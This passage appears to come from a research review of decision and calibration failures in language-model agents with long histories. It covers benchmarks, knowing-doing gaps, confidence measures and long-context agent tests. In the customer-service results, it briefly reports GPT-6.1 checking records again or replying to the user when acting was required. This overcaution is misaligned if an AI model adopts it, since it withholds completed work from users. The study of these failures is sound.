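|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 73.1 |
| Clef-27B | 66.4 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 76.0 |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.6 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 80.9 |
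| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 85.2 |

In these systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Wrong choices were still more common after a misreading. The systems chose wrongly 30% to 38% of the time when they had at least one fact wrong, compared with 10% to 21% when they had them all right. Most errors follow correct reading partly because the six systems got every fact right in 83% to 94% of states. The share of errors that follow correct reading is larger in more accurate systems, partly because they misread less often.

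### Whether the facts settle the action

A wrong action after correct answers points to bad choosing only if the questions covered everything the choice depended on. Suppose the task is to put a clean knife in a drawer, and the questions cover only where the agent is and what it is holding. The agent could answer both correctly and still misread whether the knife is clean, which determines whether it should go to the drawer or the sink.

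Li and colleagues turn this into a test that doesn't involve a model. They take all the states *s* in a group *S* that have the same goal, rules and correct answers, and check whether at least one action is acceptable in every one of them. If *G*(*s*) is the set of acceptable actions in state *s*, the condition is:

⋂ₛ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, over all *s* in *S*

The states need to be compared all together, not just in pairs. If the acceptable actions are A or B in one state, B or C in another, and A or C in a third, every pair of states has an acceptable action in common, but no action is acceptable in all three.

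The ordinary states in the benchmark don't reliably meet this condition, so some errors in the "facts right, action wrong" column may come from a fact that nobody asked about.

### Errors that gather on the same states

If the errors that systems make with all the facts right were random noise, different systems would make them on different states. To test this, the researchers took the 14 fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time and shuffled each system's errors of this kind among states of the same kind and difficulty. After shuffling, 16% of these errors fell on states where at least seven systems had erred this way. In the real data, 56% did. All 14 systems made this kind of error on the same 141 states, while by chance there would be no states on which all 14 did.

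Seven of the 14 systems are Qwen3.8-27B or descend from it, so shared ancestry may explain some of the overlap. It can't explain all the overlap, because the other seven systems also failed on the 141 states. The correct choice in those states may depend on a fact that the questions left out, or it may be hard to make even with all the facts. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of them, compared with 88% of all states.

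### States built so that the facts suffice

To remove this ambiguity, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states in which the facts determine the correct action. In half, a home robot follows a house protocol, and in the other half, a support agent follows a refund policy. Each state lists four rules and a default action, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds. For example, the support agent might have to replace an item that arrived damaged, and otherwise refuse a refund after 30 days.

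The history establishes eight yes-or-no facts, and later events can reverse any of them. Four determine which rule applies. The other four are distractors, each making an action outside the procedure look plausible. The system chooses from nine actions. The table shows how often three systems chose correctly with different inputs (OpenAI Decisions is OpenAI's service for choosing among listed options).

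| Input | Jev (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | OpenAI Decisions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History | 79.1 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| All eight facts, without the history | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| History plus the four relevant facts | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| History plus the four irrelevant facts | 75.1 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| History plus the system's own earlier answers | 96.8 | 95.5 | 93.7 |

Jev answered almost perfectly from the history when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. It also applied the rules perfectly when given a list of the facts. But it chose the wrong action in about a fifth of the states when it had to find the facts and apply the rules in a single call.

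Appending the relevant facts raised Jev's accuracy by 18 percentage points even though it made the input longer, so length can't explain this failure. Appending irrelevant facts in the same form lowered accuracy by four points, so the gain didn't come from just having a summary at the end. Jev's own earlier answers helped almost as much as the correct facts, although an ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from them, because they contained only information already in the history.

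Jev made 251 errors when given only the history. In 125 of them, it skipped the first applicable rule and applied a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it acted on a distractor, and in 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. Moving the relevant evidence to the end of the history raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and removing the distractors raised it by 8 points. Only a summary that put the facts in one place brought accuracy close to perfect.

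The paper concludes that Jev and Qwen3.8-27B fail to gather scattered evidence before they apply the rules. Correct answers to direct questions don't fully separate misreading from bad choosing, because a system that can find a fact when asked for it may not find it when asked what to do next.

Other systems failed for different reasons or rarely failed. Removing the distractors raised Clef-27B's accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%, so its main problem was acting on true but irrelevant facts. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone, without written reasoning. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8% from the history and 100% from the facts alone. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors came from misreading. Appending its own earlier answers raised its score only to 93.1%, because those answers contained the same mistakes.

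When the rules are explicit, ordinary code can apply them to the model's factual answers. Doing so raised Jev's accuracy to 99.6%. A method that uses less computation asked Jev to decide again, with those answers appended, only when its confidence was below 70%. It required a second decision in 38% of states and raised accuracy to 93.2%.

### When the missing piece is a plan

Restating the facts helped much less on ordinary states. In a sample of 2,783, appending the correct answers to the factual questions raised Jev's accuracy by 4.0 points, appending its own answers raised it by 2.1, and listing the questions without answers raised it by 1.8. Appending Jev's own answers corrected 32% of the errors it had made on states where it answered every factual question correctly, but also caused errors on some states it had previously got right.

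An experiment on 644 ALFWorld states compared the effects of giving Jev a fuller set of facts and telling it the next sub-goal, such as going to the appliance that can clean the held object. Jev's accuracy was 71.6% without either. The facts raised it by 5.3 points, the sub-goal by 16.3, and both together by 21.3. When asked for the sub-goal directly, Jev got it right only 66.8% of the time. Many of its errors on household tasks therefore look like planning failures.

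Extra facts can also mislead a model. In some states, the agent had seen one object it needed but not another. Adding a list of places it hadn't visited led Gemma-4-31B to go searching instead of fetching the object it had seen, and its accuracy on these states fell from 65.9% to 34.1%. A harness could cause a similar problem by adding a correct but incomplete summary to the agent's history.

In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain Jev's errors differently. They argue that Jev can judge options from information in its input but fails when it must first predict something, such as an opponent's move. They tested this with small games in which the action with the highest average payoff was not the best reply to a rational opponent. Jev chose correctly in 33% of these games. When asked separately to predict the opponent's move, it was right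 90% of the time, and when the team added Jev's prediction to the input, it chose correctly 94% of the time. In 24 of the 26 cases where the prediction was wrong, Jev chose the best reply to the move it had predicted.

This explanation fits the missing sub-goals. In ALFWorld, Jev solved 31% of games by itself and 87% when a program showed it what each action would lead to. The explanation fits the 1,200 constructed states less well, because everything Jev needed there was already in its input. In both experiments, though, Jev could do each part of the task separately but often failed when it had to do both in one call.

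### Longer histories, greater distances and edited facts

Most of these histories were short. Jev's provider billed 209.2 million input tokens for the 65,228 items in the full benchmark, or about 3,200 per item, and most of the systems accepted no more than about 32,000 tokens. The results therefore don't cover the 50,000 to 100,000 token range where users report trouble.

Accuracy still fell in some of the longer histories. In ALFWorld states where the agent had already seen the object it needed, Jev's accuracy was 89% after at most three steps and between 68% and 78% after more. In histories of up to 23 steps, Clef-27B and Gemma-4-31B stayed within about ten points of their accuracy on short histories. Jev and Clef-27B lost more accuracy when the agent still had to search. Once the history exceeded seven steps, Jev fell from 72% to 48% and Clef-27B from 91% to 55%, while Gemma-4-31B stayed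 between 72% and 82%.

A longer search also gives the agent more visited places to remember, so the problem gets harder as the history grows. The researchers came closer to isolating distance by inserting up to 15 valid but irrelevant steps between the decisive observation and the choice. None of the 14 fast systems with higher accuracy lost more than three points. If diluted attention or unfamiliar distances cause errors in agents, they probably do so only in far longer histories. Since closeness to the decision made so little difference here, moving evidence to the end of the constructed histories may have helped by bringing the facts together.

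The systems did depend on their histories. Removing the history from the ALFWorld states used in the distance test lowered Jev's accuracy from 87.2% to 13.7%. In BabyAI-Text, where the current view usually shows what to do, accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 70.1%.

The stronger systems usually followed changed rules when the text stated them explicitly. In TextWorld games with altered cooking rules, they did so in 90% to 99% of states. They did worse in customer service when a changed record meant that the existing policy required a different action. Jev, Clef-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but switched to the required action in only 22% to 57% of matched cases. Eikos-27B did best, switching in 72%.

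### Confidence in the chosen actions

Li and colleagues also measured calibration. They grouped each system's choices into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the choices:

calibration error = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of choices in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of choices. Excluding two very inaccurate systems that had larger errors, the error ranged from 2.6% for Cygnet, a method for reading choices from an open Gemma model, to 26.6% for Vega-27B. Jev's error was 6.8%.

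Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Vega-27B chose correctly 78% of the time with an average confidence of 51%. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 79% of the time with an average confidence of 98%, which gave it a calibration error of 19.1%. A rule that triggers a second opinion below 70% confidence would flag many of Vega-27B's correct choices and miss most of Gemma-4-31B's errors. These averages combine histories of all lengths, so they don't show how confidence changes over a long run.

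### Errors that cost little or nothing

To measure how much the wrong actions mattered, the researchers replayed them in the three simulators and computed the shortest way to finish the task afterwards. Most errors added no more than one step in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but about half added two or more in BabyAI-Text. Reading correctly made errors less common and, in TextWorld, less serious. There, 20% of errors after a misread fact made the task impossible to complete, compared with 6% of errors with all facts right.

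Some actions scored as wrong were as good as the accepted ones. They made up 5% to 42% of the fast systems' errors, depending on the system and simulator. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made with all the facts right, they made up 34% in ALFWorld, 64% in BabyAI-Text and 96% in TextWorld. GPT-6.1's figure of 85% in the first table therefore includes many choices that were no worse than the accepted ones. In customer service, GPT-6.1 sometimes replied to the user or checked a record again when the benchmark's accepted answer was to act, and this caution counted as an error.

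Other labeling errors biased the result in the opposite direction. In 303 ALFWorld states, the label named the wrong one of several pieces of furniture at the same location, so systems that had read the text correctly appeared to have misread it. Excluding these and 95 other doubtful states raised the share of Jev's ALFWorld errors that occurred even though it had all the facts right from 66% to 71%.

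The test also covers single choices in histories that scripted players produced. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) let Jev choose every action itself. It completed 35% of unseen ALFWorld tasks and often repeated actions that had changed nothing.

### Knowing and doing in models that write their reasoning

Researchers call the failure to act on available knowledge the knowing-doing gap. It also occurs in models that write out what they know just before they act. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B choose among buttons with different average payouts. They asked it to use a standard method, in which it had to compute a score for each button by adding a bonus to the average payout, larger for buttons it had tried less often, and then press the button with the highest score.

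The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction), and the button its calculations favoured only 21% of the time. Scattered evidence probably doesn't explain this, because the model had just written the scores down. When the researchers made it try every button first, it performed almost as well as the standard method, so its main weakness was that it explored too little.

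The team also repeated one action up to 100 times in the history. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, became more certain and chose the repeated action 96% of the time. Gemma 2 27B became less certain and chose it 14% of the time, but still relied too much on buttons that had already given high rewards. Neither model chose well, even though entropy fell in the first and rose in the second. These were small models from 2024, and the button games lasted only 50 steps.

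Newer models show a similar gap in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage a company's stock for 26 simulated weeks and write down each week what they thought was going wrong. A model scored 0 if it did as well as a simple ordering rule that ignored all warning signs, and 1 if it matched a planner that saw the same data.

| Model | Disruptions noticed (%) | Score |
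|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 |

The models detected nearly the same share of disruptions but handled them very differently. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port but ordered nothing while its shelves were empty, because it counted the goods stuck behind the blockage as incoming stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with costly measures that continued after the canal reopened.

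A model that correctly names a disruption may still not know how long it will last. The planner knew the true probabilities, while the models had only a description in words, so part of the gap between them may reflect missing knowledge. The stock shortages are also hard to interpret. They were more common in disrupted weeks that the models diagnosed than in ones they missed, probably because severe disruptions are easier to notice.

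*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes, which are simple programs trained to read a model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its internal activity. In repeated two-player games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The estimates also responded less accurately to new evidence as play continued, and by the tenth round the correlation between the models' updates and ideal ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, although the prompts were still short. Reading can therefore also get worse over a long interaction, even when bad choosing causes most of the loss.

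Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used probes to compare decisions before and after reasoning. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. They split the expected regret of each move into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

The belief-action gap is the value lost by not taking the best action given what the model appears to believe. The value of perfect information is what the model would gain by knowing its exact situation. Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.27, so the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better. Yet those beliefs appeared less certain, as the entropy of the decoded beliefs rose from 1.49 to 2.09.

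The measured entropy may have risen partly because the probes identified the agent's position less accurately after reasoning. When the researchers asked the model directly about its situation, its uncertainty fell slightly as it settled on a move. They inferred the values of the moves from the model's own choices, so this regret measures how consistently the model followed its apparent preferences rather than how well it reached the goal.

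## Measurements of how sure models are when they go wrong

Researchers have found that as its context grows, a language model sometimes becomes less sure of its choices and sometimes becomes surer while making more mistakes. The result depends largely on what makes the context longer and on how they measure certainty.

### Four measures of certainty

| Measure | What the researcher records | Example after a failed login repair |
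|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over the next token | The model gives 95% to the token that begins an edit |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is | The model rates its repair as 90% likely to work |
| Disagreement between samples | How much repeated attempts differ | Six of ten attempts edit the login file and four edit the session file |
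| Abstention | How often the model declines to answer or asks for more information | The model asks the user for the server's error log |

These measures can move in different directions. For example, a model can answer confidently in each of ten runs but give a different answer each time.

Each measure also has its own biases. Perplexity is a score based on token probabilities, and it is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident model can get a better (lower) score than a hesitant model that is right more often. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that the stated confidence of commercially available models tended to be too high. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a long history makes a task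 harder, overconfidence may therefore grow even if length has no direct effect on confidence.

### Fewer second thoughts after irrelevant text

*Reasoning Shift* gave olympiad mathematics problems to five models that reason before answering. When 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem, the models' accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points and their reasoning became 14% to 51% shorter.

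Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking its answers. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B used 12.4% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36.1%.

The shorter reasoning might have needed less checking, so the researchers ran a resampling test. They took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the context. In a related test, they asked the model at the same point how confident it was in its partial solution. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

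| Share of cases (%) | No padding | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning ended | 21 | 26 | 46 |
| New text contained "wait" | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| New text contained "alternatively" | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| New text contained "but" | 46 | 38 | 20 |
| New text contained "maybe" | 23 | 17 | 9 |
| Highest confidence rating | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.4 |

(The last row is for reasoning that the model first wrote without padding.)

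The plays are irrelevant to the mathematics, so an ideal reasoner would have given the same ratings in all three columns. The increase also appeared when the researchers cut the reasoning in half, with the share of top ratings rising from 38.0% to 57.8%.

These ratings don't prove overconfidence, because the researchers didn't compare them with the share of correct answers. The highest rating meant a 90% to 100% chance of being right, and MATH-500 is easy enough that a model with 7 billion parameters solved 95% of it, so the higher ratings may even have been more accurate. The lost checks are more likely to matter on harder problems. When the researchers ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones.

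The resampling test also shows how a model can become less predictable about whether to stop reasoning while becoming surer of its answer. If every piece of reasoning had the same chance of ending, raising that chance from 21% to 46% would raise the entropy of the choice between stopping and continuing from 0.74 bits to nearly 1 bit.

The researchers then tried to restore the checking by adding a sentence to the end of the reasoning that told the model to wait and check everything again. With the plays still in the context, this raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the plays before the recheck, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% the model scored without any padding. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, going from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, compared with 74.5% on the original problems. Missing checks therefore explain much of Gemma's loss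 but little of Qwen's.

The 46% figure is also specific to Qwen3-32B. In Gemma 4 31B, reasoning from unpadded problems ended 35.0% of the time without the plays and 35.5% with them. A single earlier exchange about an unrelated problem raised the rate to 56.8%. That result may be more relevant to coding agents, whose context consists of earlier exchanges.

### Forecasts that become surer and less accurate

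In an agent's history, much of the added text is the model's own output. Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, studied this using numbers describing how a mixture of metals separates. They gave three small Llama models 16 successive states of the mixture, about 450 tokens, and had them predict the next ten one at a time, adding each prediction to the context.

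Over the ten steps, the error grew and the entropy of the predicted numbers fell in all three models. The team suggests that the models' earlier predictions reinforced their beliefs. Entropy may also have fallen partly because a mixture that is settling down produces numbers that are easier to continue.

The same team also lengthened the input with true data and, separately, had the models predict more values for a single state.

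| What increased | Error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| True earlier states in the context | Fell | Rose, then fell |
| Values to predict for one state | Rose | Rose |
| The model's own predictions in the context | Rose | Fell |

A longer context improved the forecasts when it contained true data. Entropy was a useful warning of error in the second row but misleading in the third.

Token entropy can rise as a model continues from its own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe earlier work in which entropy per step rose and the text got worse as models wrote longer passages. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones accumulated this error about as fast as the smaller ones.

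Confidence can also become less reliable over the course of a single answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the calibration error of token probabilities in long answers rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Some methods of correcting the probabilities kept the error much lower through most of the answer. Calibration error counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so these figures don't show which increased.

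### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

By the third attempt at the login bug, the history contains two wrong diagnoses that the model wrote itself. The model may trust these more than it should. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and one possible answer to it, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were when the answer appeared as their own.

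| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of responding that the answer is true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The team presented all four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the open models raised their ratings even for answers they hadn't chosen. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

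Models often agree too readily with users, a tendency that would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is good. They improved calibration by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate it. A harness could present an agent's diagnosis in the same way.

The experiment didn't vary length, so it doesn't show that this bias grows with the history. But a longer agent history usually contains more of the model's own statements for the bias to act on.

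### Conversations that end in different places

The best-known evidence that models become less consistent comes from Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he needs 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

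Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split over several turns than when the models received the original, complete instruction. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original score. The loss therefore came mainly from spreading the information over several turns rather than from the new wording.

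The researchers ran each task ten times with each model and format. For the resulting scores *S*, which range from 0 to 100, they defined two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude is how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. In the divided conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same task averaged about 50 points.

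These figures suggest that the models could still do the tasks but did them less consistently. However, the measures exaggerate this when a run can only score 0 or 100, as in four of the six tasks. For example, if a model succeeds in nine of ten runs with the complete instruction and two of ten with the divided one, the usual method of calculating percentiles gives an aptitude of 100 in both cases, while unreliability rises from 10 to 100. The entire loss is counted as unreliability, even though the model now fails most of the time and a majority vote might fail too.

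Lowering the temperature reduced the unreliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by 50% to 80% when all the information came in one message. In the divided conversations, it reduced GPT-4o's unreliability by only 15% to 20% and didn't help GPT-4o-mini. Even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability stayed at around 30 points.

One explanation is that small early differences lead to different conversations, and the model then relies on whatever it assumed in each. In the experiments, models often proposed a complete solution too early and kept building on it after new information arrived. A model could do this while being nearly certain at every step, so its answers would vary between conversations even though it was confident in each wrong answer.

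Restating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the complete instruction. After the restatement, the model had all the information it needed, along with a record of its earlier attempts.

This study tests the effect of turns more than the effect of length. Most of the conversations were short, and the loss appeared with as few as two turns. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

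### Bias and variance in longer runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues asked whether models that reason longer or take more actions fail more consistently or less. They split the error into two parts and calculated how much of it comes from inconsistency:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 means that all of its error comes from variation between runs. For coding tasks, the team ran each agent 30 times and recorded which of the project's tests its code passed. If the code passes a given test in a share *p* of the runs, then:

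error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent's code passes each of two tests half the time. The average error is 0.5, and half of that is variance. If the code always passes one test and never passes the other, the average error is still 0.5, but none of it is variance.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on science questions and with the number of actions on SWE-bench Verified. Harder problems tend to produce longer runs, so the team split the runs of each problem at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs still had much higher error-incoherence.

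Average accuracy was about the same in both halves, so this is weak evidence that longer runs contain worse decisions. If total error stays constant while variance makes up a larger share of it, bias must be smaller.

Uncertainty may also cause longer reasoning. A model that is uncertain between two answers will probably reason for longer and give different answers in different runs. Raising the limit on how much a model could reason improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

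In a simpler experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models continued from their own earlier steps, variance made up a growing share of their error. Bao and colleagues also fed each forecast back into the context, but found that entropy fell. The two results are compatible, because a model can become more certain within each run even as its runs diverge.

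### When confidence predicts that an agent will fail

*Last Step Matters*, by Li and colleagues, tested whether an agent's confidence can warn a supervisor early that the agent is going to fail. Five open models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At every step, they also stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated successful runs from failed ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run ranks above a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

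Stated confidence at the last step scored 0.85 on average. Halfway through a run, no signal scored above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help.

Measures based on token probabilities were less reliable. For Kimi K2.6, the largest model, perplexity at the last step scored only 0.53 to 0.58, depending on the benchmark. Disagreement between eight runs of the same task usually did somewhat worse than stated confidence, though one version did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Measuring disagreement also requires all the runs to finish, so it can't provide an early warning.

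The team attributes this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches. The fourth search combined the clues and led to the right person, and confidence rose to 95% as the agent checked the answer. The first ratings applied to lines of search that the agent soon abandoned, so they were little use for predicting whether it would succeed.

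Such changes of direction occurred in 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern also held among tasks of similar difficulty. But after the last change the agent is also closer to the end of the run and has more evidence, so the timing alone doesn't prove the explanation.

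Coding agents gave better early warnings. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence on TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work through a command line.

| Model | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.655 | 0.851 |

The researchers point out that a coding agent's actions change files, which makes it harder to abandon an approach. The coding agents did change direction less often than the web-search agents. A coding agent's early doubts therefore deserve more attention, although even the best score taken halfway through a run would misrank more than a fifth of pairs.

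In the web searches, the agents were badly overconfident, but less so at the end. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs eventually succeeded. At the end, average confidence was 65%, and the calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Final confidence was 15 points higher than in the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded, and 6 points lower when it failed. Confidence therefore became more accurate as the history grew, probably because the longer history contained more relevant evidence.

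The team then found that restarting the task when the agent's final confidence was below 90% gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped below 80% during the run. The two methods took a similar number of steps.

These results are about progress through a run, not the number of tokens in the context. At step 20, a harness can't determine whether the agent is halfway through or nearly finished.

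### Questions with no answer in the text

A model can also respond that the information it needs is missing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that all 26 models tested were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of documents than with 32,000. Some questions were about things that weren't in the documents, and most models invented answers to these more often as the text grew.

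| Model | Invented answers at 32,000 tokens (%) | At 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.4 | 12.4 |

The comparison uses each model's best temperature and hardware at each length, so the settings may differ between the two columns.

Chroma found nearly the reverse in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which often responded that a long chat history didn't contain the answer when it did. The models and questions differ, but in both cases the decision to abstain poorly matched whether the text contained the answer.

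### Entropy and value in the same situation

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models continue to express high confidence as they lose track of a long conversation. Much of its support is indirect, since it cites *Lost in the Middle* and the work of Laban and Hayashi, which measured models' performance, not their stated confidence. It also surveys the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4 and finds none that compares confidence with correctness. Developers may have such measurements that they left out of these reports.

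A search found no studies that measured both the entropy of a model's choice and the value of its actions in the same situation, as the history grew. So it is hard to say how often a coding agent at 100,000 tokens is confidently wrong and how often it is undecided.

*Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) measures regret, the value an agent loses when it relies on short notes instead of its full history. In text-based cooking games, agents won nearly every time with a 128-token note that contained the necessary facts, but at most 17% of the time with notes written by models that had only been prompted to write them. Regret grew with the number of steps before the agent needed a fact, but it doesn't show how sure the agents were.

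The button games of Schmied and colleagues came closer to measuring how sure models are when they go wrong, because the researchers knew the value of each button and could see how the model spread its choices. One model became more certain and another less. But the histories in these games repeated a single action, so they were far less varied than a coding agent's record of files, edits and test results.

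## Benchmarks of agents whose history grows

Benchmarks that score whole tasks resemble ordinary use more closely than tests of a single choice do, and some cover the 50,000 to 100,000 tokens at which users report trouble. Agents usually finish far fewer tasks at those lengths than at short ones. But a longer history often comes with more work or a harder search, so a lower score doesn't prove that the length worsened the agent's decisions.

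*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents with unrelated tasks inserted into their history. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives agents the same office tasks with increasingly large collections of emails, spreadsheets and database records. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about long recorded histories.

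| Benchmark | Published | Model and release date | Score at a short length | Score at a long length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | December 2025 | o4-mini, April 2025 | 46.2% (nothing inserted) | 21.2% (150,000 tokens) |
| Web tasks | December 2025 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 44.4% (nothing inserted) | 2.7% (150,000 tokens) |
| AgentLongBench | January 2026 | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Over 50% (32,000 tokens) | Over 50% (2 million tokens) |
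| LOCA-bench | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 96.0% (8,000 tokens) | 14.7% (256,000 tokens) |
| LOCA-bench | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 72.0% (8,000 tokens) | 21.3% (256,000 tokens) |

### Unrelated tasks in a web agent's history

Chung and colleagues started with 56 web tasks that agents running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 had already completed. They split each task into two parts, the second depending on the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near an airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport". After the agent finished the first part, the team inserted records of other tasks until the context reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They left out records of any task that the agent could reasonably have confused with the first part. The agent succeeded only if it passed all of a task's checkpoints, which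 averaged 4.5 per task.

Success rates fell sharply as soon as the team inserted anything. The paper's abstract describes a drop from 40–50% to less than 10%, but o4-mini, the only one of the four models run with built-in reasoning, stayed well above 10%.

The insertion changed where the agent started the second part, as well as the length of its history. With nothing inserted, the agent began the second part on the website where it had finished the first. After an insertion, it began on the website of the last inserted task and had to work out that it should go back. A short insertion would create the same problem, so part of the loss probably comes from switching tasks rather than from the number of tokens.

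Across all lengths, the agent never returned to the right website in 48% of runs with Claude 3.7 and 72% with GPT-4.1. In most of these runs, it carried on with the last inserted task. For instance, an agent that needed a park map from the Six Flags website might keep searching Yelp for restaurants. In 37% of runs with o4-mini and 43% with Llama 4, the agent returned to the right website but still failed. One agent returned to a cruise line's website but forgot the port and the destination, so it ran a general search and stopped.

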